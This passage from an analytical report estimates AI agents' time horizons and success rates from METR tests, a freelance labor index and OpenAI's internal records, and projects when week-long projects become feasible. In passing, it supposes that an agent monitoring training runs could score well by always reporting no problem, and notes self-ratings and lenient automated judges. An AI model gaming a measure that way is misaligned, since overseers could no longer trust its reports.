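where n is the number of projects, p the pass rate and v the variance of the logarithm of project length, about 1.84 here. For a model at 2.5 percent, the slope is uncertain by about 0.6 in either direction, so a flat line is weak evidence. For Fable 5 the margin is about 0.26. A true slope of 0.86 would almost certainly have produced a visible decline.

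Errors in the human times are another possible explanation. The freelancers reported their own hours, sometimes long after the job, and random errors in length flatten any curve. If their reports are as noisy as METR's single timed attempts, a slope of 0.86 would look like a slope of about 0.5, which is still well outside Fable 5's margin. Brand and Burnham also found that the reported hours correlate well with what the clients paid, so the reports can't be mostly noise.

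The more likely explanation is that an hour of human work can be harder for a model in some fields than in others. Ord argues that long tasks fail because each stretch brings another chance of a fatal error. This works if an hour of human time contains about the same number of chances in every kind of work. Judging from the ten public projects, Brand and Burnham think the index's multimedia jobs take people so long because they involve many fiddly details. Adjusting a few hundred of these by hand is slow for a person, but a model that generates the whole image may handle them in a single step. According to the Center, professionals can quickly transcribe music and playtest a real-time game, which the models can't do, while the models finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

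The three tests that Brand and Burnham reviewed don't line up by length either. These were the best scores in February 2026:

| Test | Average human time | Best score | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | 30% | A language model with a rubric |
| GDPval | 7 hours | 74% | Human experts |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | 4% | Human experts |

The shortest tasks were far from the easiest. Mercor's designers deliberately made theirs hard for models and surrounded them with irrelevant files, while GDPval's tasks are mainly research and writing, with everything needed supplied. These differences mattered more than length, even though GDPval's tasks were more than three times as long.

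The largest set of human judgments comes from the research group MIT FutureTech. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks derived from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. It examined whether AI models suddenly master narrow sets of tasks (crashing waves) or improve gradually on many tasks at once (a rising tide), and found little sign of crashing waves. In the second quarter of 2024, models completed about 60 percent of tasks that take people around an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they completed more than 70 percent.

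This is much slower than METR's trend would predict. If an agent's horizon doubles every 131 days and the slope is 0.86, an agent with a 60 percent chance on a task of fixed length should reach about 92 percent fifteen months later. Even if the horizon doubles every 196 days, it should reach 86 percent. Agents may be improving at different speeds on software and general office writing. The remaining failures on office tasks may also come from problems that a longer horizon doesn't fix, such as misjudging what a reader needs.

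The best score on the freelance index gained 3.3 in log-odds in just over a year, while the office tasks gained less than half a point in fifteen months. Part of the freelance gain came from better tools and budgets, and the index records only the best agent. Many freelance projects also depend on skills that the early agents barely had, such as operating design software. A model that acquires one of these skills can suddenly pass a whole group of projects. Mertens and colleagues restricted their study to text tasks that language models could plausibly do from the start, so it would not capture such jumps. If the trend in their data continues, models will complete most of these text tasks at a minimally sufficient standard 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030.

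### Wrong yardstick or wrong moment

The Center allows that the flat relationship may change as models improve. The mix of projects is a better reason to expect this than random noise in low scores, since Fable 5 was already far enough above the floor for a steep decline to show. For example, an invented index could contain only transcription jobs, which are usually short for people and hard for AI, and illustration jobs, which are usually long for people and easier for AI. If four fifths of the 4-hour projects were transcription and three quarters of the 30-hour projects were illustration, the larger share of easier work among the long projects could hide an effect of length.

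| Projects | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription, 4 hours | 10% | 80% |
| Transcription, 30 hours | 4% | 50% |
| Illustration, 4 hours | 40% | 90% |
| Illustration, 30 hours | 20% | 60% |
| All 4-hour projects | 16% | 82% |
| All 30-hour projects | 16% | 58% |

The weak agent does at least twice as well on short projects as on long ones of the same kind, but its overall results are flat across project lengths because most of the long projects are of the easier kind. The strong agent can do both kinds of work, so the mix matters less and the effect of length shows in its overall results. In this example, a time horizon is useless for the weak agent on the whole index but useful within each kind of work. For the strong agent, it is somewhat useful in both cases.

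Evidence from outside the index shows that, within one kind of work, agents succeed less often on longer tasks. This holds for METR's software tasks and for OpenAI's own research work, where agents succeeded on 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. But that decline is too small to explain a success rate as low as Fable 5's on the freelance projects. Lacking a skill or a way to check the result reduces success on those projects more than a few extra hours of work do.

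The Center analyzed project length in July, when the best model had passed 38 projects. Fable 5.2 has passed 99, enough for at least a rough comparison of short and long projects within the larger fields. If longer projects in the same field are no harder for Fable 5.2, human time is a poor measure of difficulty for this work at any level of ability. If they are harder, the flat lines in the July analysis came from the mix of projects, and length should begin to matter on the whole index as agents learn the skills they still lack.

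## Success rates recorded inside AI companies

Researchers chose METR's tasks and the freelance projects to test AI models, but AI companies also have records of how agents do on the everyday work their own staff give them. Nobody adapted that work to make it easy to grade, and the person who assigned it often learns whether the result was good. OpenAI published two reports based on such records in 2026, and Google DeepMind published a chart.

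In its November report, OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46 percent of tasks of two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Both rates are still lower than METR's results would suggest for an agent with a 16-hour horizon. On a curve with METR's typical slope, such an agent would complete about 82 percent of the shorter tasks and 71 percent of the longer ones.

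### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI described its basic method in September. An AI system that it calls an agentic classifier reviews a session and decides whether the agent did what the researcher asked. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It excludes sessions with uncertain outcomes and omits any point on its chart based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

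Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why an evaluation crashes on long inputs, a task that would take a person three hours. If the agent changes the code, the evaluation runs to the end, and the researcher moves on, the task counts as a success in the two-to-four-hour band. If the researcher has to tell the agent halfway through to look in a different file, it counts as an assisted success. If the researcher closes the session without comment and nothing else shows what happened, the task isn't counted.

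In the six months to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. The November figures count only success without help, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that OpenAI used an updated method for them, so they are not directly comparable with the September figures. Success without help is the better match for METR's horizons, because METR's agents also work alone. It may slightly understate what agents can do, though, because a researcher who steps in to save time never finds out whether the agent would have succeeded alone.

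The dropped sessions could change the success rate considerably. If 30 of every 100 sessions had no clear outcome and agents succeeded in 46 percent of the other 70, the true rate could be anywhere from 32 to 62 percent. The sessions with a clear outcome probably also include more work that is easy to check, which agents do best.

Agents' work can also appear finished but contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting, so agents need close supervision, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts from its October 6 mathematics release the next day, after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. A classifier run on the day of release could have counted all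 17 as finished.

In September OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents are still far from doing such work reliably on their own. A curve through the two October figures gives them about a 17 percent chance of completing a task of three eight-hour days without help. This estimate is consistent with the announcement, because OpenAI's definition allows human direction and sets no success rate.

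### Large differences between kinds of work

The November report also breaks down success by type of work. The highest and lowest figures in the table come from EconoTimes, which says they cover August 1 to October 18. The others come from OpenAI, TechRadar and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

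| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Some rows may overlap because communication and analysis are broader categories than the rest. The top and bottom rows differ by 54 points, while the two length bands in October differed by 11 points. As on the freelance index, the kind of work matters more than a few extra hours.

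Agents do more than twice as well at monitoring training runs as at launching them. Part of the reason may be that monitoring has an easy default answer. If nothing is wrong with 70 percent of runs, an agent that always reports no problem is right 70 percent of the time. Launching has no such default, because the run fails unless the agent gets every setting right. OpenAI's figures don't show how much of the 79 percent success rate on monitoring comes from noticing real faults.

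Some evidence from outside the classifier supports the high success rate for technical questions. OpenAI's researchers ask one another for help in an internal channel, and the number of new questions there fell in 2026. Attendance also dropped at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. Researchers would probably have kept asking their colleagues if the agents' answers were mostly wrong.

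People still make most of the decisions about what to try. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output in the September data. In interviews for the November report, researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models, iXBT reports. Some pre-training researchers said they had worked out ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. The staff also thought they were better than agents at judging code, data and scientific writing.

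### Naam's comparison

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses these records to argue that benchmark trends greatly overstate what agents can do. He puts the 80 percent horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and nine minutes for Google's. The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart resembles OpenAI's but covers only one period, so it can't show a trend. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists the model's card as updated on October 13, so the chart dates from about the same time as OpenAI's October data.

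The two figures are not quite comparable because Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools, but describes no such adjustment for Google.

For the benchmark side, Naam uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, the 80 percent horizon doubled with about every five-point rise in the index. Naam applies this rule to newer models and gets horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. That implies 80 percent horizons of about 9 hours and 6 hours respectively. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of rapid AI progress by the AI Futures Project, was too high by a factor of more than 100.

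Naam claims that the gap is widening, which would matter more than its size. He acknowledges that a large gap would not matter much by itself, since a factor of 100 is about seven doublings, or a little over two years at one doubling every four months. But he finds that the 80 percent horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. If he is right, agents may need much longer to become reliable on real work than the benchmark trend suggests.

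Naam's chart has been used in the debate about AI timelines. A critic called Mouthy Infidel had cited exponential growth on METR's chart, the Epoch index and RE-Bench as evidence for very short timelines. In reply, Hanania, a commentator who regards AI as a normal technology, reproduced Naam's chart to show that such graphs can mislead. Reproducing the chart does not test the growth rate.

The main objection to Naam's claim about growth is that the 50 and 80 percent horizons METR measured have risen at very similar rates. If real work followed the same pattern, the 80 percent horizon at OpenAI would have grown as fast as the 50 percent horizon.

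### A fit to two length bands

The success rates that OpenAI gives for March and October are enough for a rough check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) fits curves to grouped results in a similar way when a benchmark publishes scores only for, say, easy, medium and hard problems. With two length bands, the curve passes exactly through both points. Let L₁ be the log-odds of success on the two-to-four-hour tasks and L₂ the log-odds on the four-to-eight-hour tasks. The midpoints of the bands on a logarithmic scale are 2.83 and 5.66 hours, so the longer tasks are twice as long, and

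β = (L₁ − L₂) / log 2

h = 2.83 hours × e^(L₁/β)

The 80 percent horizon is then h divided by 4^(1/β), as before. All figures below the success rates in the next table are calculations, not published results.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| L₁ | −1.21 | −0.16 |
| L₂ | −1.90 | −0.62 |
| Slope β | 1.00 | 0.66 |
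| 50 percent horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80 percent horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The 50 percent horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, or one doubling every five months. That is slightly slower than the 131-day doubling time METR found for models released since 2023, and much slower than the 89 days it found for models released since 2024. The 80 percent horizon grew far less, at a pace that would double it in about a year and a half.

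On a first reading, this supports Naam. The 16 minutes match his figure partly by coincidence, because he adjusted his upward and the fit uses OpenAI's published rates unadjusted. The Epoch index has been rising by about 14 points a year, and OpenAI's internal version of it by 16.4, as TechRadar reports. At those rates, and with five points per doubling, the 80 percent horizon should have grown three to four times from March to October, but it grew 1.3 times.

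The difference arises because success rose more in log-odds on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which made the curve flatter. A flatter curve reaches 80 percent at a shorter length. Finding that length means extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of 15 minutes, where there is no data, so a small change in slope has a large effect.

The two curves cross at about eight minutes if extended far enough. For shorter tasks, the fit implies that October's agents succeeded less often than March's. That would be surprising for newer models, and suggests that something other than ability affects the curve for short tasks.

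Rounding alone makes the 80 percent horizon uncertain. OpenAI gives its rates in whole percentages, so 23 percent could be anything from 22.5 to 23.5. The 80 percent horizon could therefore be anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes in March and from 13 to 21 minutes in October, so it could have more than doubled or even fallen between those months. Rounding affects the 50 percent horizon much less, and its doubling time stays between about four and six months.

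The change in slope could also be due to chance. Each band would need about 1,700 independent tasks in each month for the difference between the March and October slopes to be twice its standard error. OpenAI's staff use agents so heavily that they plausibly ran that many tasks, but many sessions come from the same people and projects, so they are not independent.

A curve with METR's typical slope of 0.86 in both months fits the rates OpenAI published almost as well. It gives 22 and 14 percent for March and 48 and 34 percent for October, all within two percentage points of the published rates. But on this curve the 80 percent horizon grew from 8 to 30 minutes, about as fast as one would predict from the Epoch index. The next table adds two other assumptions.

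| Assumption | 50% horizon, March to October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates as published | 51 min to 2 h 13 min | 5.0 months | 13 to 16 min |
| Same slope in both months | 39 min to 2 h 33 min | 3.6 months | 8 to 30 min |
| One request in five is impossible | 1 h 12 min to 4 h 8 min | 3.9 months | 19 to 44 min |
| Classifier becomes too lenient | 54 min to 1 h 37 min | 8.2 months | 17 to 18 min |

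The table supports Naam's low estimate of the horizon at 80 percent reliability, since none of the October values exceeds 44 minutes. It neither confirms nor refutes his claim that the gap is widening. Naam used OpenAI's monthly figures, so his growth estimate may rest on more data than two bands provide. Success rates on tasks of 10 to 60 minutes would be the best evidence, because the 80 percent horizon falls in or near that range under every assumption.

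In OpenAI's data on this kind of work, each doubling of task length multiplied the odds of failure by 2.0 in March and 1.6 in October. METR treats time horizons as meaningless on a benchmark when this multiple is below 1.28 for more than half the models. On the freelance index, success did not decline with task length. One possible reason for the difference is that most of OpenAI's tasks involve code and computing systems, so they vary less in other ways that could hide the effect of length.

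### Impossible requests and a lenient judge

Naam says that uncertainty about ambiguous and unsolvable requests doesn't change his conclusions much. That seems right for the size of the gap. The third row of the table assumes that one request in five was impossible, for example because the data the researcher asked about no longer existed. Dividing each success rate by 0.8 gives the rate on the possible requests. With this adjustment, the October horizon at 80 percent reliability rises to 44 minutes, still only a twelfth of the 9 hours that Naam's rule predicts.

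The growth rate is more sensitive to these impossible requests. In March agents failed most long tasks anyway, so a few impossible ones made little difference. By October the same impossible requests accounted for a larger share of failures. Without them, the 80 percent horizon more than doubles in seven months instead of rising by a quarter. A fixed share of impossible requests therefore makes progress look slowest at high reliability, which is where Naam finds it slow. Nobody has published an estimate of that share at OpenAI, and the figure of one in five is only an illustration.

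The classifier could bias the trend in the opposite direction, making progress look faster than it was. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge for freelance projects became more lenient toward newer models. If OpenAI's classifier changed as much, wrongly accepting 3 percent of failures in March and 12 percent in October, the true October success rates would be 39 and 26 percent, and the 50 percent horizon would have doubled only every eight months. The risk is probably smaller at OpenAI because the classifier often has a record of what the researcher did next. But that record may end days before the researcher discovers a mistake.

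Errors in the estimated task lengths could also account for part of the low 80 percent horizon. Each band spans only a factor of two, so an estimate off by that much puts a task in the wrong band. Random errors of this kind make the two bands look more alike than they are, which flattens the curve and shortens the horizon. They would explain the change between March and October only if the estimates became noisier, which could happen as researchers handed over less familiar kinds of work.

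### Colleagues and newcomers

METR's longest published 80 percent horizon, about three hours for Claude Mythos Preview, is 12 times Naam's 16 minutes. The remaining factor of about three in the 33-fold gap comes from extending the relation between the Epoch index and the horizon to newer models, for which METR has published no horizon. These models are probably better than Mythos Preview on METR's tasks, but nobody has confirmed by how much.

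Insiders' speed could explain much of the remaining factor of 12. METR's contractors were 5 to 18 times slower than its maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to a colleague who knows the project, a 16-minute task there would take one of those contractors between 80 minutes and nearly five hours, a range that includes the three hours for Mythos Preview. If the estimates refer instead to a skilled newcomer, something else must explain most of the gap.

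When a company decides what to delegate, the relevant time is how long a task would take its own employees. If a member of a team at OpenAI could do a task in 15 minutes, it matters little to their manager that an outsider would need three hours. Naam's figure may therefore be a fair measure of the work that agents can reliably take over from employees, even if it is weak evidence that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

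Real requests are also messier than METR's tasks and aren't graded by a program. METR's 18-issue study implied a horizon at least 3.3 times shorter under human review. Multiplying that by a fivefold insider advantage gives a factor of about 17. This is only a guess, since both numbers come from tiny samples and may partly measure the same effect, but it does show that these two effects could explain a gap of this size.

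### What researchers choose to delegate

The mix of tasks almost certainly changed between March and October, though the analysis so far treats it as constant. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI warns that its staff may now delegate different tasks, in which case better agents would not be the only reason for the rise.

Researchers probably hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI found some evidence for this, since delegation of higher-level and longer tasks became more common in 2026. Sorting tasks by length corrects for only part of the change, because a two-hour task that a researcher would not have trusted to an agent in March may be harder than the two-hour tasks she did hand over then.

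The mix of work also shifted toward tasks that agents do well. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category of agent output in January. By August, use had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring runs, which had the highest success rates in November. If agents did only monitoring and inference code, with fixed success rates of 79 and 25 percent, raising monitoring from 10 to 40 percent of their work would lift overall success from 30 to 47 percent. A shift that large within a single length band seems unlikely, but a smaller one could account for some of the rise from 23 to 46 percent.

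Researchers also use agents more than they did. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing per day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October, when the heaviest tenth of users each used about $23,000 or more per day. Over the year, agents' working time per researcher rose from half an eight-hour day to 5.7 such days, according to iXBT. More than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16.

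People who run 16 agents at once can tolerate failures. They can try an idea that will probably not work, or give the same problem to three agents and keep the best answer. If each agent succeeds 46 percent of the time and the outcomes are independent, at least one of three succeeds 84 percent of the time. The researcher then usually gets a usable result, even though more than half of the recorded sessions fail. The real benefit is smaller because agents' failures are far from independent, as METR's repeated runs show.

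Researchers value agents with these success rates. In a survey of 101 people in OpenAI's research organization, the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer to a separate question was 30 percent of the team's computing power. These trades were hypothetical, and people who build coding agents may think unusually well of them. But an agent that fails half its tasks can still save time if its failures are easy to spot and the researcher would not otherwise have tried the task.

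Success rates are also selective at a larger scale, because they cover only the work that people delegate. Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, which reached 26 percent in August. The Rundown AI explains that Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that the index weights tasks by the time they would take a human. A company that gave agents only the easiest quarter of its work could report a success rate near 100 percent and a share of no more than 25 percent, while one that tried agents on everything might report a low success rate and a larger share. Anthropic's index also has a weakness, because it relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

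Outsiders can check little of this because OpenAI and Google chose what to publish and the sessions are private. Naam largely leaves Anthropic out of his comparison because it has not released similarly detailed data, and he criticizes the company for making METR redact the most telling evidence from an assessment of its AI research. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt about its own trend by keeping a fixed sample of past requests, with the code as it was at the time, and running each new model on them. Researchers could then grade the results without knowing which model produced them.

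## When multi-day projects would become feasible

No agent is close to completing 40-hour projects, about a week's work for one person, well enough for a company to accept the result 80 percent of the time. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. If the trends continue, agents would reach the 40-hour level between 2027 and 2038. Most of that range comes from the assumed growth rate, and very little from the length of the project.

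### The delay rule

If the length of task that agents can handle doubles every T months, agents that fall short by a factor of F need T × log₂ F months to catch up. When several factors multiply, their logarithms add:

delay = T × (log₂ L + log₂ R + log₂ M)

L is the length of the project divided by the current 50 percent horizon. R is the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon. M, the messiness penalty, is how many times shorter the horizon is on messy work judged by people than on METR's test tasks.

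Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 percent horizon of about 16 hours when Anthropic released it in April 2026. With a fivefold reliability gap and a tenfold messiness penalty, the distance to the 40-hour project is:

| Gap to close | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From 16 hours to 40 hours | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| From 50 to 80 percent reliability | 5 | 2.3 |
| From test tasks to messy work | 10 | 3.3 |
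| Total | 125 | 7.0 |

At 3.6 months per doubling, METR's first-suite rate for models released since 2024, the seven doublings needed for a 40-hour project take 25 months, so it becomes feasible in May 2028. At the long-run rate of seven months per doubling, they take 49 months, which gives May 2030. An 80-hour project would need only one more doubling.

The tenfold penalty is the weakest input. METR's study of 18 open-source issues implied that human review shortened the horizon by a factor of at least 3.3, and of about 17 if the true merge rate was 5 percent. At the faster growth rate, a penalty of 3.3 moves the date up to November 2027 and a penalty of 17 moves it back to August 2028. At the slower rate, the dates are mid-2029 and October 2030.

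Multi-day projects would become feasible later if the standard were 99 percent success instead of 80 percent. On METR's logistic curve, the 99 percent horizon is about 1/200 of the 50 percent horizon, while the 80 percent horizon is one-fifth of it. The stricter standard therefore adds 5.3 doublings, which moves the date to December 2029 at the faster rate and June 2033 at the slower one.

Some kinds of work would take longer to become feasible. METR found that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At the faster rate, a project that depended on that skill would become feasible 19 to 24 months after a comparable software project. The January note that reports this finding also estimates Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

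The rule assumes that the factors are separate, but they may overlap. Maintainers rejected Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code partly for lapses such as formatting errors, which a more reliable agent would make less often. The messiness penalty may therefore include some unreliability that the rule already counts, which would make the dates too late.

### Starting from recorded work

A second calculation starts from real work, so it doesn't require a guess about messiness. Naam puts the 80 percent horizon on OpenAI's internal work at about 16 minutes in October 2026. That figure already reflects both the messiness of the work and the required reliability, so the horizon only has to grow to the length of the project. Reaching 40 hours would take a 150-fold increase, or 7.2 doublings.

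| Doubling time | From 16 hours on METR's tests, April 2026 | From 16 minutes on recorded work, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (newer suite, models since 2024) | December 2027 | July 2028 |
| 3.6 months (first suite, models since 2024) | May 2028 | December 2028 |
| 131 days (newer suite, models since 2023) | October 2028 | May 2029 |
| 7 months (long-run trend) | May 2030 | January 2031 |

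The two columns agree less closely than their gap of seven or eight months suggests, because their starting points are six months apart. Dividing 16 hours by 5 and then by 10 gives a horizon of 19 minutes on messy work in April. If that had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached an hour by October, almost four times Naam's figure.

So either the penalty was more than tenfold or models are improving more slowly on messy work than on the tests. Naam estimates that the newest models have an 80 percent horizon of about nine hours on METR's kind of task, which implies a 33-fold penalty. The penalty falls to 18-fold if OpenAI's success curve kept the same slope, and to 12-fold if one request in five was impossible.

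If OpenAI's time estimates are for insiders, the job in the second column is also larger than the one in the first, because a week's work for an insider could take a newcomer several weeks.

The projected date depends much more on the growth rate than on the starting point. In the fit to OpenAI's two length bands, the 80 percent horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes between March and October, a doubling time of about 19 months. At that pace, agents would reach 40 hours in early 2038.

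But that pace can't continue alongside the growth of the 50 percent horizon, which doubled every five months in the same data. If both rates held until 2038, agents would complete half of all projects that take 300 million hours, yet fail one in five that take a week. Either the 80 percent horizon must speed up or the 50 percent horizon must slow down. The 80 percent horizon already grows faster under the two alternative readings of OpenAI's data. If the slope is the same in both months, it doubles every 3.6 months and reaches 40 hours around August 2028. If one request in five is impossible, it doubles about every six months and reaches 40 hours a year later.

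### The freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index requires a different projection. Its success rates do not fall with project length, so it has no time horizon to extrapolate. A projection can instead extend its automation rate along a straight line, in either percentage points or log-odds. A log-odds line allows for slow gains near zero, where most projects are far too hard, and near 100 percent, where most are already easy.

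| Scores used | 50 percent, log-odds line | 50 percent, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% in October 2025, 15.8% in July 2026 | February 2027 | spring 2028 |
| 2.5% in October 2025, 41.3% in November 2026 | December 2026 | February 2027 |
| 2.5% in October 2025, 21.3% in November 2026 | June 2027 | June 2028 |

The November score tests the projections in the first row. The log-odds projection was that the best agent would reach 41.3 percent in January 2027, and the straight-line projection was late 2027. Claude Fable 5.2 reached that score by November 10, 2026, earlier than both, though the log-odds projection was much closer.

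The last row uses Claude Opus 5.5 instead of Fable 5.2. Changing that one model moves the date by six months on one line and 16 months on the other, and the next few releases will show whether Fable 5.2's jump was typical. All three rows also count gains from better tools and larger budgets as improvements in the models.

Agents would reach the higher standard of passing 80 percent of the projects, rather than half, in May 2027 on the log-odds line and November 2027 on the straight line, with Fable 5.2 included. Both projections assume that the remaining projects are like the ones agents have already passed. Some may depend on skills that agents lack entirely, such as playtesting a real-time game, or on software that the test machines can't run. If so, the curve would flatten well before 80 percent.

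### Does the gap stay fixed?

These dates reflect three different views of why agents do worse on real projects than on tests.

If messiness shortens every model's horizon by the same factor, horizons on real work grow as fast as horizons on tests but lag by a fixed time. A tenfold reduction would mean a lag of 12 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, or 23 months if they double every seven. The best evidence for a constant factor is that models improved at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner halves of METR's tasks, and that the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown together. OpenAI's records are also consistent with it, since the 50 percent horizon in them doubled every five months, only slightly slower than METR's 131 days (about 4.3 months). But METR's comparison of messier and cleaner tasks ends with models released in April 2025, and none of its tasks were very messy.

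The gap could instead be widening, because companies train mostly on work that a program can check. If horizons on tests double every 3.6 months and horizons on messy work double every seven, the ratio between them triples each year. A tenfold penalty in April 2026 would grow to about a hundredfold by May 2028, when a 40-hour project would become feasible if the penalty stayed constant. The horizon on messy work would instead reach 40 hours in May 2030.

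Data on office work offer some support for even slower growth. In the MIT FutureTech study, models' success on text tasks of a fixed length rose from about 60 to more than 70 percent in fifteen months. If success falls with task length at METR's typical rate, a rise from 60 to 70 percent equals three quarters of a doubling in time horizon, or one doubling every 20 months. This is close to the 19 months from OpenAI's two length bands, though the agreement may be a coincidence.

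On the third view, length is the wrong measure for mixed work. The evidence comes from software as well as from the flat results on the Remote Labor Index. SWE-Lancer is a set of 1,400 freelance programming jobs from Upwork, with payouts totaling more than $1 million, according to Kwa and colleagues. According to METR, OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's chance of completing it. METR calls price a decent proxy for hours and says the reason for the result is unknown. Since every SWE-Lancer job is software work, the finding weakens the argument that the index's results are flat because it mixes music, video and 3D modeling. But price is an imperfect proxy for length, since a client may pay more for an urgent fix than for a long routine job.

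If a project's length doesn't affect whether agents succeed, a 40-hour animation project becomes feasible at about the same time as a four-hour one, once agents have the necessary skills. The most skeptical view of task horizons therefore gives the earliest dates, in 2027. Those dates apply to self-contained freelance work with a complete brief, not to OpenAI's research tasks, where success rates do fall as tasks get longer.

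Separate results by field for Fable 5.2 would help decide between these views. So would OpenAI's success rates on tasks under an hour.

### Published forecasts

Most published forecasts concern test tasks, and few of them include a reliability or messiness factor.

| Forecast | Predicted event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 50 percent horizon of one work month (167 hours) | mid-2028 to mid-2031 |
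| METR, January 2026 | The same, on a linear extrapolation | 2030 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 50 percent horizon of 24 hours | end of 2026 |
| Cotra, March 2026 | 50 percent horizon over 100 hours | end of 2026 |
| AI Futures Project's model | First "Automated Coder" | 2028 to 2050, depending on one parameter |

Kwa and colleagues made their forecast when the best horizon was under two hours. By April 2026 it was 16 hours, only 3.4 doublings short of a month. Agents would reach a one-month horizon in April 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, or in March 2028 if it doubled every seven, just before the forecast range begins. Applying both the fivefold and tenfold factors moves those dates to December 2028 and July 2031, respectively. Kwa and colleagues allowed for large errors of this sort, arguing that even if their measurements were off by a factor of 10, in under a decade agents would independently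 complete a large share of software tasks lasting days or weeks.

Cotra raised her forecast within two months of making it. The suite she looked at had 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. She concluded that after ten more months of progress, agents would probably fail fewer than half of 24-hour tasks. Her new forecast applies to tasks like METR's. On extremely well-specified work, such as writing a C compiler, she thought agents already had horizons above 100 hours. For such projects the messiness penalty is less than one, and a 40-hour project may already be feasible.

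Task horizons would have to double every 3.3 months to grow from 12 hours in February to 100 hours by December. If Todd's indirect estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models is right, Cotra's first forecast was too low and her second too high.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts vary most because its model lets the doubling time change. METR argues that horizon growth must eventually become faster than exponential, because an AI that could do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon. The AI Futures Project's model has a parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last, and changing it alone moves the forecast for the first Automated Coder, an AI that could take over a company's programming, from 2028 to 2050.

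A simple version shows why. If each doubling takes d times as long as the one before, n doublings take

T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

The next table starts from T = 3.6 months.

| d | 7 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19 months | 2.6 years |
| 1 | 25 months | 6 years |
| 1.1 | 34 months | 17 years |

For the 40-hour project, these values of d move the forecast date only from November 2027 to February 2029. Over 20 doublings, they move it by more than 14 years. Forecasts of a week-long project are therefore much less sensitive to the shape of the curve than forecasts of full automation.

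The Project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, has moved to the early end of the range. In November 2026, Mother Jones quoted him as writing that the intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle of AI systems improving AI, "will be happening in 2027 after all". Naam's comparison with recorded work suggests a later date, since the Project's original 2025 scenario had agents completing months-long tasks by now.

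### Splitting up longer projects

All of these extrapolations assume that longer projects are harder. Cotra doubts that this holds beyond a few weeks. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to split among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long software project divides fairly easily, and a project of several person-years almost always should be divided. If all large projects could be divided this way, agents that consistently finished 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the parts.

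Cotra expects this to work only partly. Breaking a six-month project into pieces clear enough for workers to complete without understanding the whole might itself be a two-month task. But agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they could keep far more thorough records than human teams do. One of her colleagues at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, so a project that can be split up would count as shorter.

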